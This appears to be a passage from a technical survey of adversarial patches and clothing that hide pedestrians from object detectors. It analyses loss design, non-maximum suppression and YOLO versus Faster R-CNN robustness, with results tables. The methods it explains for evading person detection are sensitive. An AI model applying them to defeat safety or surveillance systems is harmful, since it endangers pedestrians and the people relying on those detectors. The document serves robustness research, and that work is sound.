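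Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, study a related attack in which the patch need not touch the objects. They suspect that DPatch works poorly because the single box responsible for the patch dominates its loss, so the loss can fall while the detector still finds everything else. Their own loss includes every grid cell that a real object overlaps, and their patch lowered the mAP of YOLOv3 from 55.4 to single digits. However, DPatch is meant to make the detector report the patch, while their attack is meant to make it miss the objects, so the result does not isolate the effect of the number of boxes in the loss.

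So the choice of rule for universal hiding patches rests mostly on reasoning, which fairly clearly disfavors a plain mean over every box. It doesn't settle whether a maximum for each person or a hinge with a margin would work better.

### One-stage and two-stage detectors

Researchers often use the same rule for one-stage and two-stage detectors. Xu and colleagues use their maximum on YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, while *DPAttack* and *RPATTACK* each apply their own rule to YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. Zhu and colleagues found that the weighted sum worked best and the strongest box worked worst on both YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN. There is no good evidence that the best rule differs between the two types of detector.

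There is still reason to expect a difference, at least in the cut-off. On a one-stage detector, a box no longer counts as a detection once its confidence falls below the detection threshold. In the earlier Faster R-CNN example with 1,000 proposals, a box's objectness had to fall below 0.02 to keep the box from reaching the second-stage head. The squared hinge loss of Wu and colleagues stops lowering a score at 0.27, and a box with that score would still have reached the head. Any further effect on the detection would have to come from features that the two stages share.

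Another difficulty with a loss on the head's class scores is that the proposals change as the patch does. A maximum includes only the strongest current proposal, whereas a sum over a dense set, as Xie and colleagues used, also includes its close neighbours. This is a reason to target many boxes when attacking a two-stage detector, but Xie and colleagues varied the number of proposals and did not compare rules for combining them.

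## How non-maximum suppression affects hiding

In most detectors, non-maximum suppression (NMS) reduces the many boxes around a person to one, and its rules determine how many of those boxes a patch has to eliminate to hide the person.

### The algorithm on four boxes

NMS is a greedy algorithm, meaning that it takes the best remaining box at each step and never revises a choice. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, describe the usual procedure:

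1. Discard every box that scores below the detection threshold.
2. Sort the remaining boxes of one class by confidence.
3. Move the top box to the output.
4. Delete every other box whose IoU with it reaches a limit, often 0.5.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no boxes remain, then go on to the next class.

Suppose two people stand side by side, each filling 100 by 300 pixels. Boxes A, B and C belong to the first person. A fits exactly, B lies 10 pixels too far right and C lies 30 pixels too low. Box D fits the second person and lies 60 pixels to the right of A.

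| Box | Person | Confidence | IoU with A | IoU with B | IoU with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 0.90 | – | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| B | first | 0.85 | 0.82 | – | 0.68 |
| C | first | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.68 | – |
| D | second | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

With a detection threshold of 0.4 and an IoU limit of 0.5, NMS outputs box A, deletes boxes B and C, and then outputs box D. If a patch on the first person lowers A's score to 0.10, the threshold removes A, and NMS outputs B, deletes C and outputs D. If the patch also lowers B's score below 0.4, NMS outputs C instead. The patch hides the first person only when A, B and C all score below 0.4.

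Non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes a box only after keeping another that overlaps it and scores at least as high. At least one box in any group of overlapping boxes therefore stays in the output, so NMS alone cannot hide a person who stands apart from others.

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) can hide a person whose box overlaps a stronger one nearby. If the second person stood only 30 pixels to the right of the first, boxes A and D would have an IoU of 0.54, and NMS would delete D even without a patch. A patch could in principle cause the same error by moving a person's boxes towards a neighbour's. Most implementations run NMS separately for each class, so a confident "teddy bear" box does not delete the "person" boxes it overlaps unless the detector ignores labels during NMS.

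### Computing the loss before or after NMS

In the four-box example, a sum of scores computed after NMS includes only A and D. B and C don't affect the patch until A drops out, and then only B enters the sum. The optimizer therefore has to lower the scores of the first person's boxes one after another. A sum computed before NMS includes all four boxes, so the optimizer can lower all their scores together.

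Whether the loss is computed before or after non-maximum suppression (NMS) matters much less when the loss uses the maximum confidence, because NMS always keeps the box with the highest confidence. However, once every box is below the detection threshold, the final output is empty. A loss computed from that output has no gradient, so it cannot push confidences further below the threshold to create a safety margin. NMS can also change a loss on the maximum objectness, because it ranks boxes by confidence and may delete the one with the highest objectness.

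Non-maximum suppression (NMS) provides no useful gradient, so researchers usually work with the unfiltered scores. In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) optimized 280 patches on 28 detectors and took the maximum score before NMS and the final sigmoid. Cao and colleagues also compute their loss from the unfiltered predictions on the patched image.

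### TriPatch's three losses

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, from April 2026, presents a method called TriPatch that includes a loss aimed at NMS. Its researchers argue that when a patch attacks only one part of a detector, the other parts can compensate. They combine three losses, along with a term that keeps the patch smooth and its colours printable:

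- **Confidence loss.** This is the mean confidence of the "person" boxes above a cut-off.
- **Box loss.** For each of those boxes and each real person, this multiplies the IoU of the two by the box's confidence, then averages the results.
- **NMS loss.** For each pair of boxes among the K most confident, this computes the expression below, then averages over the pairs.

log(1 + e^(IoU − 0.5)) × c₁ × c₂

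Here c₁ and c₂ are the two confidences, IoU is the overlap of the two boxes, and 0.5 is the usual NMS limit.

Minimizing this loss pushes confident boxes apart, because its first factor rises steadily with their IoU. NMS deletes only boxes that overlap, so it then deletes fewer of them. The researchers say the loss makes these boxes more likely to suppress each other by encouraging them either to spread out or to overlap beyond the NMS limit, but spreading out has the opposite effect and the formula never rewards more overlap. Even if a loss did push the boxes together, NMS would keep the strongest one.

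Suppose two boxes on one person have confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 and an IoU of 0.8. The detection threshold is 0.5.

| Change | Loss for the pair | Boxes reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 1 |
| The IoU falls to 0.2 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Both confidences fall to 0.4 | 0.14 | 0 |

Separating the boxes lowers the NMS loss by about a third but gives the person a second detection. Lowering the confidences reduces the loss much further and hides the person. Separation can at most halve the loss, because the overlap factor ranges from 0.97 for identical boxes to 0.47 for boxes that do not touch, whereas the product of the confidences can fall to zero. This product is the part of the NMS loss that clearly helps hiding, and it has much the same effect as the confidence loss.

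The optimizer may still both move the boxes and lower their scores. Which it does more depends on which is easier for the patch, and the formula does not determine that.

### What the ablation can show

The TriPatch researchers ran their ablation on YOLOv5 with the INRIA photographs. The complete method lowered mAP to 6.19 from a clean value that is 100 by construction. Removing any one of the three losses weakened the attack, so the researchers conclude that all three are essential.

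The ablation supports only the narrower conclusion that the NMS loss as a whole helped lower mAP in this set-up. It does not separate the effects of the loss's two factors, the overlap and the product of confidences. Removing the loss removes both, so the remaining attack also acts less strongly on the scores. A better control would keep the product and replace the overlap factor with a constant. If the attack stayed equally strong, moving the boxes would have contributed nothing.

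The NMS loss could also improve the measured result, a lower mAP, without hiding anyone. If it separates boxes without lowering their confidence enough, the detector reports extra boxes, which count as false positives and can lower mAP. An ablation that also counted people with no box at all would show whether the loss hides people or only adds boxes.

The researchers repeated the complete method with four random seeds and found similar results each time. They do not report repeats for the reduced versions, so it is hard to judge how much of a small difference in the ablation could be due to chance.

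### Daedalus floods the output with boxes

Daedalus, the attack by Wang and colleagues, also pushes boxes apart, but does so to make NMS fail. One version of its loss includes the average IoU between pairs of boxes, which TriPatch's NMS loss also penalizes. Unlike TriPatch, Daedalus raises the confidences towards 1. The boxes then pass the threshold, overlap too little for NMS to delete them, and fill the output with false detections.

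Most of the experiments add noise to a whole image and attack YOLOv3, which scores 10,647 boxes per image. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of keeping the boxes from overlapping, on ten images. The table gives the share of images on which each version managed to reduce its own loss by 70%:

| Method | Success | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the IoU of every pair | 20% | 2,376 seconds |
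| Shrink the boxes and move their centres apart | 40% | 1,549 seconds |
| Shrink the boxes only | 70% | 1,337 seconds |

Shrinking the boxes is enough because small boxes with different centres no longer overlap. It also avoids comparing every pair, which explains at least part of the time saved.

Even at the weakest setting, at least 90% of the reported boxes were false positives, and at the strongest, 99.9% were. The detector's mAP fell from 45–59% to at most 17.8%, and to zero at all but the weakest settings. Changing the IoU threshold between 0.5 and 0.95 made little difference to the stronger attacks. Soft-NMS, a variant that lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, also failed to stop the attack because it responds to overlap just as ordinary NMS does, and the shrunken boxes hardly overlap.

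An alarm that responds to people would go off constantly under this attack, even though mAP is zero. A zero mAP can therefore come from an empty output or from one full of false boxes.

### Fragmented boxes

A hiding patch can cause a milder version of this effect, in which the detector stops reporting a box around the whole person but reports smaller boxes on parts of the body. Wu and colleagues saw several of these smaller boxes on people in adversarial shirts. Cao and colleagues describe cases with one box on the head and another covering the patch and the lower body.

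NMS usually does not remove these fragments. A box of 60 by 80 pixels around the head and shoulders has an IoU of only 0.16 with the 100 by 300 box around the whole body. Any box that lies inside the body box and covers less than half its area has an IoU below 0.5 with it, so NMS keeps both boxes if both pass the detection threshold.

NMS can also delete the better of two badly placed boxes. Suppose a patch has suppressed all the accurate boxes on a person, leaving two. One lies 20 pixels to the side, with an IoU of 0.67 with the person and a confidence of 0.5. The other lies 45 pixels to the side, with an IoU of 0.38 and a confidence of 0.6. The two boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.60, so NMS keeps the more confident one and deletes the one that would have counted as correct. The person then counts as missed, although the remaining box covers 55% of the body.

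Cao and colleagues argue that losses that use only the scores make the detector less likely to give well-placed boxes high confidence, which allows boxes with less overlap and moderate confidence to become the final output. To explain the box that includes the patch and the lower body, they suggest that the patch may have come to resemble a human head. The detector would then find a small person made up of the patch and the legs.

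In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between attacks that weaken a person's features across the whole body and attacks that draw the detector to patterns within the patch, which they say produces false detections. A simpler possible explanation is that detectors train on many photographs of partly hidden people, so a head above an unfamiliar rectangle may look like someone standing behind an object. Counting the fragments that a plain patch produces would help separate these explanations.

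### How fragments change the measurements

In two hypothetical cases, a detector still draws correct boxes around two of four people, each with a confidence of 0.8. In the first case, the other two people get no box. In the second, each of them gets a box around the head with a confidence of 0.9.

| The other two people get | AP | Usual success rate | People with no box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 50% | 50% | 50% |
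| A head box each | 21% | 50% | 0% |

AP is lower in the second case, even though the detector detects everyone, because the head boxes rank above the correct ones. Precision is 1/3 at the first correct box and 2/4 at the second. The usual success rate is the same in both cases because the head boxes overlap the people too little to count.

If the detector also keeps the correct boxes, fragments can lower AP without raising the success rate, as in the earlier example of patch B.

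Wu and colleagues count fragments as errors when they measure physical attacks. To calculate AP for the person with the adversarial pattern, they remove all predicted boxes that do not overlap that person. This excludes false alarms elsewhere in the image but keeps the fragments, which do overlap the person. They also report a stricter success rate, which counts an attack as successful only if no box remains at all. By that measure, shirts with the YOLOv2 pattern succeeded about half the time on YOLOv2.

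Wu and colleagues' poster test also shows how the choice of measure affects a comparison between patches. They optimized one YOLOv2 patch with random changes in brightness, angle and position, and another without them. The first did better by AP, but its lead shrank when they used success rates. Part of its advantage by AP may therefore have come from extra or misplaced boxes rather than from people disappearing.

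Cao and colleagues provide figures that separate the two outcomes. They optimized patches on YOLOv4 with T-SEA and with their own three-part loss, and averaged the results on INRIA over other detectors. By the usual rate, their patch was more successful, at 54.59% compared with 41.42%. But only 17.36% of images contained a person whom no box touched, compared with 23.27% for T-SEA. The patch that caused more misses under the usual definition thus made people disappear completely in fewer images. (The comparison is not exact, because one rate counts people and the other counts images, and a neighbour's box can also touch a person.)

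Results from real video also depend on whether a box around only part of a person counts as a detection. *DePatch* (2024) defines success as the share of video frames in which the detector makes an incorrect detection, which could include frames with a partial box. Cao and colleagues instead drove slowly towards a pedestrian and measured the longest time without any detection. This was 0.40 seconds with the patch of Thys and colleagues, 0.30 with T-SEA and 2.30 with Cao and colleagues' own patch. The small difference between the first two means little, because Cao and colleagues could not control the lighting and positions exactly.

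### Detectors trained to give one box per object

Some detectors learn to report each object only once, so they need no NMS. DETR learns this because its training matches each object to a single prediction. RT-DETR, a faster descendant, is trained on the same principle.

YOLOv10 has two output heads. One learns from several boxes per object, as in earlier YOLO models, and is normally used only in training. The other learns from a single box per object. This design has not replaced NMS throughout the YOLO family. YOLO11 and YOLOv12 use NMS, while YOLO26, released in 2026, again works without it by default.

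The main reason to expect easier hiding from a detector trained to give one box per object is that fewer other boxes can replace the one a patch suppresses. Suppose a conventional detector gives four boxes on a person confidences of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70, while a detector trained to give one box per object gives them 0.90, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.4, a patch has to lower the confidence of four boxes in the first case and only one in the second.

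In detectors that don't use non-maximum suppression, a duplicate box's low score on a clean image is a poor guide to its score on a patched one. DETR's predictions exchange information before the network computes the final scores, which helps it suppress duplicates. If a patch weakens the top prediction, another may no longer be suppressed as a duplicate, and its score may rise. YOLOv10's single-box head has no such exchange, but a patch also changes the image features, so a different box may become the best match.

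Training a detector to give one box per object could also make a patch harder to optimize. A loss on the maximum score then has only one high-scoring box per person to lower. The other boxes start with scores near zero, where a sigmoid is almost flat, so even a loss that sums over all boxes gives them little gradient. If one of them becomes the highest-scoring box, the optimizer will have done little to lower its score. YOLOv10 has a second head that still scores many boxes per person, and an attack can use it to avoid this problem. Bayer and colleagues add the maximum scores of both heads in their loss. The heads share most of the network, so lowering the scores of one may also disturb the other.

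A detector without NMS also doesn't delete a person's box just because it overlaps a higher-scoring one. This removes one possible way to hide someone in a crowd, although the detector may still have learned to treat two heavily overlapping people as one.

### Patch tests on detectors without NMS

Bayer and colleagues tested their patches on YOLO models with and without NMS, and on RT-DETR. The larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were the most resistant to patches optimized on other types of detector. YOLOv9 uses NMS and YOLOv10 does not, so their shared resistance suggests NMS was not the deciding factor. Patches optimized on these two families also worked best on other detectors.

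The RT-DETR results fit the idea that patches are harder to optimize on detectors without non-maximum suppression (NMS). Patches optimized on RT-DETR were weak, and patches from most other groups of detectors worked better against it than its own did. But the same was true of YOLO-NAS, which uses NMS. YOLOv10 doesn't need NMS, yet its patches were strong, which is also evidence against a general rule unless their strength comes from the head that scores many boxes per person. Bayer and colleagues present the results as coloured grids without numbers, so we cannot compare the sizes of these effects.

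Cao and colleagues give figures for one detector without NMS, RT-DETRv2, and two with it. The table shows the share of images containing at least one person whom no box touched, averaged over patches optimized on eight older detectors:

| Patches | YOLOv8 (NMS) | RT-DETRv2 (no NMS) | YOLO11 (NMS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 34% | 39% | 44% |
| Three-part loss | 38% | 43% | 47% |

RT-DETRv2 falls between the two YOLO models with both kinds of patch, so these results provide no evidence that removing NMS makes hiding easier or harder. The figures include people hidden only because the patch covers them, and on the eight older detectors, random patches produced rates of 16% to 23%.

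The detectors in all of these comparisons also differ in size, training and network design. YOLOv10 would allow a cleaner test because its two heads use the same image features. Researchers could optimize a separate patch against each head, then test both patches on the single-box head without NMS and on the other head with NMS.

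## Whether two-stage detectors resist hiding patches better

Most direct comparisons find that hiding patches work less well on Faster R-CNN than on YOLO. The gap ranges from less than one percentage point to about sixty, and some studies find the opposite. A fair comparison has to keep three things equal:

- **Patch budget.** The patches cover the same share of each object, in the same place.
- **Attacker knowledge.** Researchers optimize each patch on the detector they test, with a loss that suits that detector and the same amount of effort.
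- **Measure.** The tests use the same images and the same definition of success, with detection thresholds that are equally strict for both detectors.

The claim is that a patch then hides fewer objects from the two-stage detector. None of the studies below meets all three conditions fully.

### Patterns computed for a single image

The largest gap comes from *DPAttack*, in which Wu, Dai and Xia computed a separate pattern for each image and attacked YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. The patterns were thin grids or star-like "asteroids" drawn inside each object's box. An attack succeeded only if the detector found no objects in the image.

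| Pattern | YOLOv4, images emptied | YOLOv4, boxes left | Faster R-CNN, images emptied | Faster R-CNN, boxes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 1 × 1 lines | 75% | 18.6% | 15.3% | 39.5% |
| Grid, 2 × 2 | 100% | 0% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Grid, 3 × 3 | 100% | 0% | 86.5% | 8.6% |
| Grid, 4 × 4 | 100% | 0% | 84.6% | 9.4% |
| Asteroid, smaller | 96.2% | 2.8% | 65.4% | 12.3% |
| Asteroid, larger | 100% | 0% | 78.8% | 7.6% |

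Faster R-CNN resisted every pattern better, but its advantage looks larger when the measure is how many images lose all their boxes. The 2 × 2 grid removed about 85% of Faster R-CNN's boxes. If an image has three boxes and each independently has an 85% chance of disappearing, all three disappear in only 61% of such images.

The 2 × 2 grid also changed more of the pixels on Faster R-CNN (1.10%) than on YOLOv4 (0.87%), because each detector's own boxes determined where the lines went. The larger area should have helped the attack on Faster R-CNN, but it may also mean that Faster R-CNN detected more objects to hide.

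The competition behind the study supplied 1,000 images, but the single-pattern tests may have used only about 52, since every success rate in the table fits a whole number of images out of 52 (61.5% is 32 of 52). Even with so few images, the difference between 52 successes and 32 is too large to be due to chance.

A stronger attack on the same competition data almost eliminated the difference between the two detectors. In *RPATTACK*, Huang and colleagues hid 99.9% of objects from YOLOv4 and 99.6% from Faster R-CNN while changing 0.42% of the pixels. They find the pixels with the largest gradients, add patches where they help and remove changes that contribute little, optimizing one pattern against both detectors at once. This version of the attack had no limit on the number of separate patches, whereas the competition allowed fewer than ten.

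Their ablation shows how much the gap depends on the quality of the attack. It uses PASCAL VOC images with sheep and limits the number of separate patches.

| How the attack chose its pixels | Objects hidden from YOLOv4 | Objects hidden from Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 87.4% | 60.4% |
| At the centre of each box | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| By gradient | 98.9% | 95.0% |
| By gradient, then refined | 99.6% | 98.3% |

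The gap shrinks from 27 points to about one. Some of that was inevitable, because the attack's success rate on YOLOv4 was already close to 100%. Faster R-CNN still kept about four times as many objects as YOLOv4 in the last row (1.7% against 0.4%). A better test would fix the success rate, say at 90%, and compare how many pixels the attack needs on each detector. Zhu and colleagues came close to such a test with fixed patches. To hide people, the patches needed about 18% of the object's area on Faster R-CNN but only 7% to 8% on SSD, a one-stage detector.

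### Universal patches on COCO

Wu and colleagues compared universal patches on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN. Both versions use the feature network ResNet-50. R50-C4 takes its proposals from a single feature map, while R50-FPN uses a feature pyramid, a set of maps at several resolutions. The table gives AP for people on COCO:

| Patch | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
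| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Random noise | 53.0 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 70.0 |
| Crop from a Seurat painting | 47.9 | 51.6 | 43.4 | 62.6 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Optimized on R50-C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| Optimized on R50-FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Optimized on YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| Optimized on YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| YOLOv2 patch, fine-tuned on R50-FPN | 25.6 | 24.2 | 18.9 | 31.6 |
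| Optimized on YOLOv2 and R50-FPN | 20.0 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 39.0 |
| Optimized on YOLOv2 and a retrained R50-FPN | 19.7 | 23.3 | 14.9 | 36.3 |
| Optimized on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and a retrained R50-FPN | 21.1 | 24.2 | 13.4 | 29.8 |

When each detector was tested with the patch optimized on it, the Faster R-CNN models kept 31% and 29% of their clean AP, YOLOv3 kept 22% and YOLOv2 kept 17%. This supports the claim that two-stage detectors resist hiding patches better, but simply covering part of the person hurt them twice as much. A plain grey patch lowered AP by about 32 points for each Faster R-CNN model and about 16 for each YOLO model. The two-stage detectors' advantage came from the smaller further drop when the optimized patch replaced the grey one, which was 21 and 27 points for Faster R-CNN and 37 and 48 for YOLO.

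The Faster R-CNN patches in the table also seem weak. The YOLOv2 patch lowered R50-C4 to 21.1 and R50-FPN to 21.5, while the patches optimized on those two models lowered them only to 24.5 and 23.5. An ideal optimizer with full access to a detector would do at least as well on its own objective as any transferred patch, because it could choose that same patch. Either the optimization didn't find the best patch, or the loss rewarded something other than lowering these scores. On the YOLO models, however, no patch beat the one optimized on that model.

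If each detector faces the strongest patch in the table, the AP is 19.7 for R50-C4, 21.5 for R50-FPN, 17.8 for YOLOv3 and 10.7 for YOLOv2. Faster R-CNN then leads YOLOv3 by only two to four points. These scores are upper limits, since a better attack could lower any of them.

Two trained copies of the same design can differ by as much as that lead. Wu and colleagues also trained their own copies of the detectors. Their R50-FPN came within 0.1 points of the downloaded one's clean AP, but its own patch lowered its AP to 18.8, compared with 23.5 for the downloaded one. For R50-C4 the figures were almost the same, 23.9 and 24.5. If a comparison uses only one trained model per design, a difference due to chance in training can therefore look like an effect of the design.

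### Printed posters

R50-FPN also held up best against printed posters, losing only a little AP, but Wu and colleagues printed no poster optimized on Faster R-CNN alone. Of the ten posters, four carried versions of the YOLOv2 patch, three carried patches optimized partly on YOLOv2 and partly on Faster R-CNN, and three were controls. Because the attacker knew more about YOLOv2 than about R50-FPN, the small loss could reflect resistance, poor transfer, or both.

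The same problem affects the adversarial shirts. The patterns optimized on YOLOv2 often hid the wearer from YOLOv2 but transferred poorly to the other detectors. Testing whether two-stage detectors resist hiding patches better would require a poster or shirt optimized on R50-FPN and photographed in the same places.

### Adversarial T-shirts

In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) kept more conditions equal. They optimized one pattern on YOLOv2 and another on Faster R-CNN, using the same training videos, area of the shirt and aggregation rule. For Faster R-CNN, the loss used the head's person probability, not the RPN's objectness. They resized all videos to 416 by 416 pixels and used a detection threshold of 0.7 for both detectors. They counted an attack as successful in a frame if the detector missed the wearer but found the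 companion in normal clothes.

| Attack | YOLOv2, digital | Faster R-CNN, digital | YOLOv2, filmed | Faster R-CNN, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74% | 61% | 57% | 47% |
| Without simulated wrinkles | 48% | 34% | 37% | 26% |
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 22% | 18% | 14% |

Faster R-CNN was harder to fool in all six comparisons. With the full method, its lead in the filmed test was 14 points indoors, 5 outdoors, and 11 with people and places that were not in the training videos. The digital test used 534 frames from 10 videos, and the filmed test used 928 frames from 24. Frames from the same video look much alike, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent frames would.

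Using the same threshold for both detectors is another weak point. At 0.7, both found over 97% of people in normal clothes, but they may not be equally strict. If YOLOv2 typically gave these people a confidence of 0.8 and Faster R-CNN gave them 0.99, a pattern would need to lower the confidence much less to hide someone from YOLOv2. Choosing thresholds that give both detectors the same number of false alarms would be fairer, and reporting the success rate over a range of thresholds would show whether the gap depends on the threshold.

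Xu and colleagues also optimized single patterns against both detectors together. When they averaged the two losses, the pattern succeeded on 60% of digital frames with YOLOv2 and 32% with Faster R-CNN. When they gave more weight to whichever detector had the higher loss, the figures were 53% and 47%, which narrowed the gap from 28 points to 6. With a shared pattern, the apparent resistance of Faster R-CNN depends heavily on how the two losses are weighted.

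### Six methods on eight detectors

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, the paper that presents TriPatch, compares six attacks on the INRIA photographs. AdvPatch is the attack of Thys and colleagues, NAP uses a GAN to make natural-looking patches, and CAP aims to work with different cameras. The table gives mAP under attack, from a clean value of 100 by construction:

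| Attack | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 5.7 | 13.9 | 8.7 | 19.7 | 13.4 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 39.4 |
| T-SEA | 1.7 | 14.2 | 4.3 | 23.1 | 8.8 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 31.2 |
| CAP | 3.3 | 13.5 | 6.2 | 21.2 | 10.8 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 35.7 |
| NAP | 12.1 | 34.9 | 10.0 | 22.6 | 19.8 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 42.5 |
| TriPatch | 0.9 | 12.0 | 2.2 | 18.9 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 28.4 |
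| UPC | 48.6 | 54.4 | 63.8 | 64.2 | 53.7 | 58.9 | 57.6 | 61.9 |

Faster R-CNN kept the highest mAP under five of the six attacks, 8 to 20 points above the most resistant YOLO model. The exception was UPC, which Huang, Gao and colleagues designed for Faster R-CNN. UPC was the weakest attack overall, and both YOLOv3-tiny and YOLOv4 resisted it better than Faster R-CNN did.

The five results are not independent, because they share the same photographs and presumably the same Faster R-CNN model. The TriPatch paper also doesn't explain how losses such as AdvPatch's, which was written for YOLOv2, were adapted to a two-stage detector. A poor adaptation would make Faster R-CNN look resistant in several rows at once.

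On COCO, Faster R-CNN still did better than most one-stage detectors but no longer came first. When tested on the detector that supplied the scores, TriPatch lowered Faster R-CNN to 8.3 and YOLOv4 only to 11.3, while the other YOLO models fell to between 0.4 and 3.6. Faster R-CNN's lead over YOLOv4 on INRIA therefore depends at least partly on the photographs.

### Textures that cover a whole shirt

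In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) found Faster R-CNN easier to fool than YOLO once the pattern covered a garment. They trained a network to generate a texture that can fill cloth of any size, so that any piece of the texture works as a patch. They made a separate texture for each detector, using a loss that lowered the average confidence of the detector's boxes.

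For the digital test, they pasted pieces of the texture onto people in the INRIA test photographs. For the physical test, they had T-shirts made with the printed textures and filmed three people turning around in them, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per shirt. The physical success rate is an average over detection thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Detector | AP in the digital test | Success rate in the filmed test |
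|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.362 | 74.3% |
| YOLOv3 | 0.511 | 70.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.419 | 93.0% |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.492 | 85.5% |

Both two-stage detectors fell between the two YOLO models in resistance in the digital test, but they were the easiest to fool in the filmed test, indoors and outdoors. A shirt with random colours never hid anyone from them, so the adversarial pattern must have caused the failures.

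The comparison with YOLOv3 needs care because Hu and colleagues halved the size of the video frames before running that detector. YOLOv3 predicts boxes from three branches, for large, medium and small objects, and the medium branch produced most of the boxes in the training photographs. The researchers suspected that their texture mainly disrupted this branch, and people in the full-size frames were too large for it. Shrinking the frames was meant to help the attack, but it still succeeded less often on YOLOv3 than on Faster R-CNN.

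Averaging over thresholds makes the test less sensitive to the choice of cut-off, but the test still does not compare the detectors at the same false-alarm rate. The study also has only one texture per detector and three wearers. Still, it is strong evidence against a general rule that two-stage detectors are safer, because the difference of about 20 points in the filmed test is larger than the opposite gap in the T-shirt study by Xu and colleagues.

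### PatchBandit and its definition of success

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) also had more success against Faster R-CNN in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*. Their attack, PatchBandit, uses only the detector's reported scores. It computes a square patch for each image, searches for a good position and enlarges the patch when progress stops. YOLOS, which appears in the table, is a transformer-based detector.

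| Patch size | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 80 pixels | 48.2% | 66.2% | 36.0% |
| Fixed at 160 pixels | 71.1% | 79.6% | 55.4% |
| Adaptive | 77.5% | 89.7% | 59.1% |

At each of the two fixed sizes, all detectors face patches of the same size, and Faster R-CNN is the most vulnerable at both. With the adaptive size, the median patch covered 0.92% of the image on Faster R-CNN and 8.32% on YOLOv5, equivalent to squares about 40 and 120 pixels wide.

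However, the attack can succeed without making an object disappear. It first finds the class with the highest confidence in the clean image, and it succeeds if the highest confidence for that class drops by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower. In one example, the detector reported a boat with a confidence of 0.91 without the patch and a cat with 0.92 with it, which counts as a success.

A patch may change an object's class more easily on Faster R-CNN than on YOLOv5. Raising the "cat" score in Faster R-CNN's softmax lowers the "boat" score, whereas YOLOv5 uses a separate sigmoid for each class and can score both high. Counting the images in which no box of any class remains on the object would show how much of the difference comes from relabelling.

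The reported confidence drops don't fit the definition either. The "Drop" column gives 0.075 for Faster R-CNN with the adaptive size, but if 89.7% of images had a drop of at least 0.25 and no patch raised the confidence, the mean drop would be at least 0.22 and the median at least 0.25. The column also tends to fall as success rises, which would be odd for a drop in confidence. If the column instead gave the mean confidence left after the attack, the value for Faster R-CNN would fit, but the 0.452 for YOLOv5 would not, because success on 77.5% of images limits that mean to about 0.30.

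The paper does not define the column, so the column is not a reliable measure of how strongly the patches affected each detector. The query counts are also inconsistent: for the same method on YOLOv5, one table lists 1,079 queries and another lists 49. These problems do not directly affect the success rates, but they are a reason not to give the results much weight until the experiment is repeated.

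### 48 detectors in a simulator

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) make a much wider comparison in *PADetBench*. They took patterns from 23 published attacks and placed them on cars, people and traffic signs in CARLA, a driving simulator. The main tests cover vehicles and people, with the same combinations of weather, distance and viewing angle for every attack. Of the 48 detectors, 25 are one-stage and 15 are two-stage detectors with convolutional backbones, and 8 use transformers.

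The detectors that resisted best were one-stage or transformer-based, not two-stage. Lian and colleagues single out the one-stage detectors EfficientNet, the YOLO series and RTMDet, and the transformer-based DDQ. Most attacks on person detection lowered recall by less than 20% of its clean value, and the strongest of them was the texture of Hu and colleagues. Some attacks on vehicle detection lowered recall by more than 70%.

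Unlike the studies above, PADetBench tests detectors against finished patterns instead of optimizing a new one on each detector. Many of its 48 detectors are newer than the attacks. A detector can do well only because it differs from the ones used to optimize the patterns, and an older model such as Faster R-CNN may do badly because some attacks, including ShapeShifter and UPC, targeted it. The benchmark shows that two-stage detectors have no general advantage against finished patterns, but it cannot show which design would best resist an attack made for that design.

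A useful extension would be to optimize a pattern on each detector in the same simulated scenes. The simulator can repeat every view exactly, so this test could compare the designs without differences in lighting or pose.

### The second classification

A patch can hide an object from Faster R-CNN by defeating either of its two stages, so examining each object twice does not explain the detector's resistance to hiding patches.

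Suppose that, under attack, the first stage passes a good box around the person to the second stage 90% of the time, and the second stage recognizes the person in 70% of those cases. The detector then finds the person 63% of the time, which is lower than either stage's rate.

The head could still help because it classifies features pooled from the proposal, whereas YOLO predicts the class from the features at one grid position. If the pooled features are harder to disrupt, the head may recognize a person that a one-stage detector would miss.

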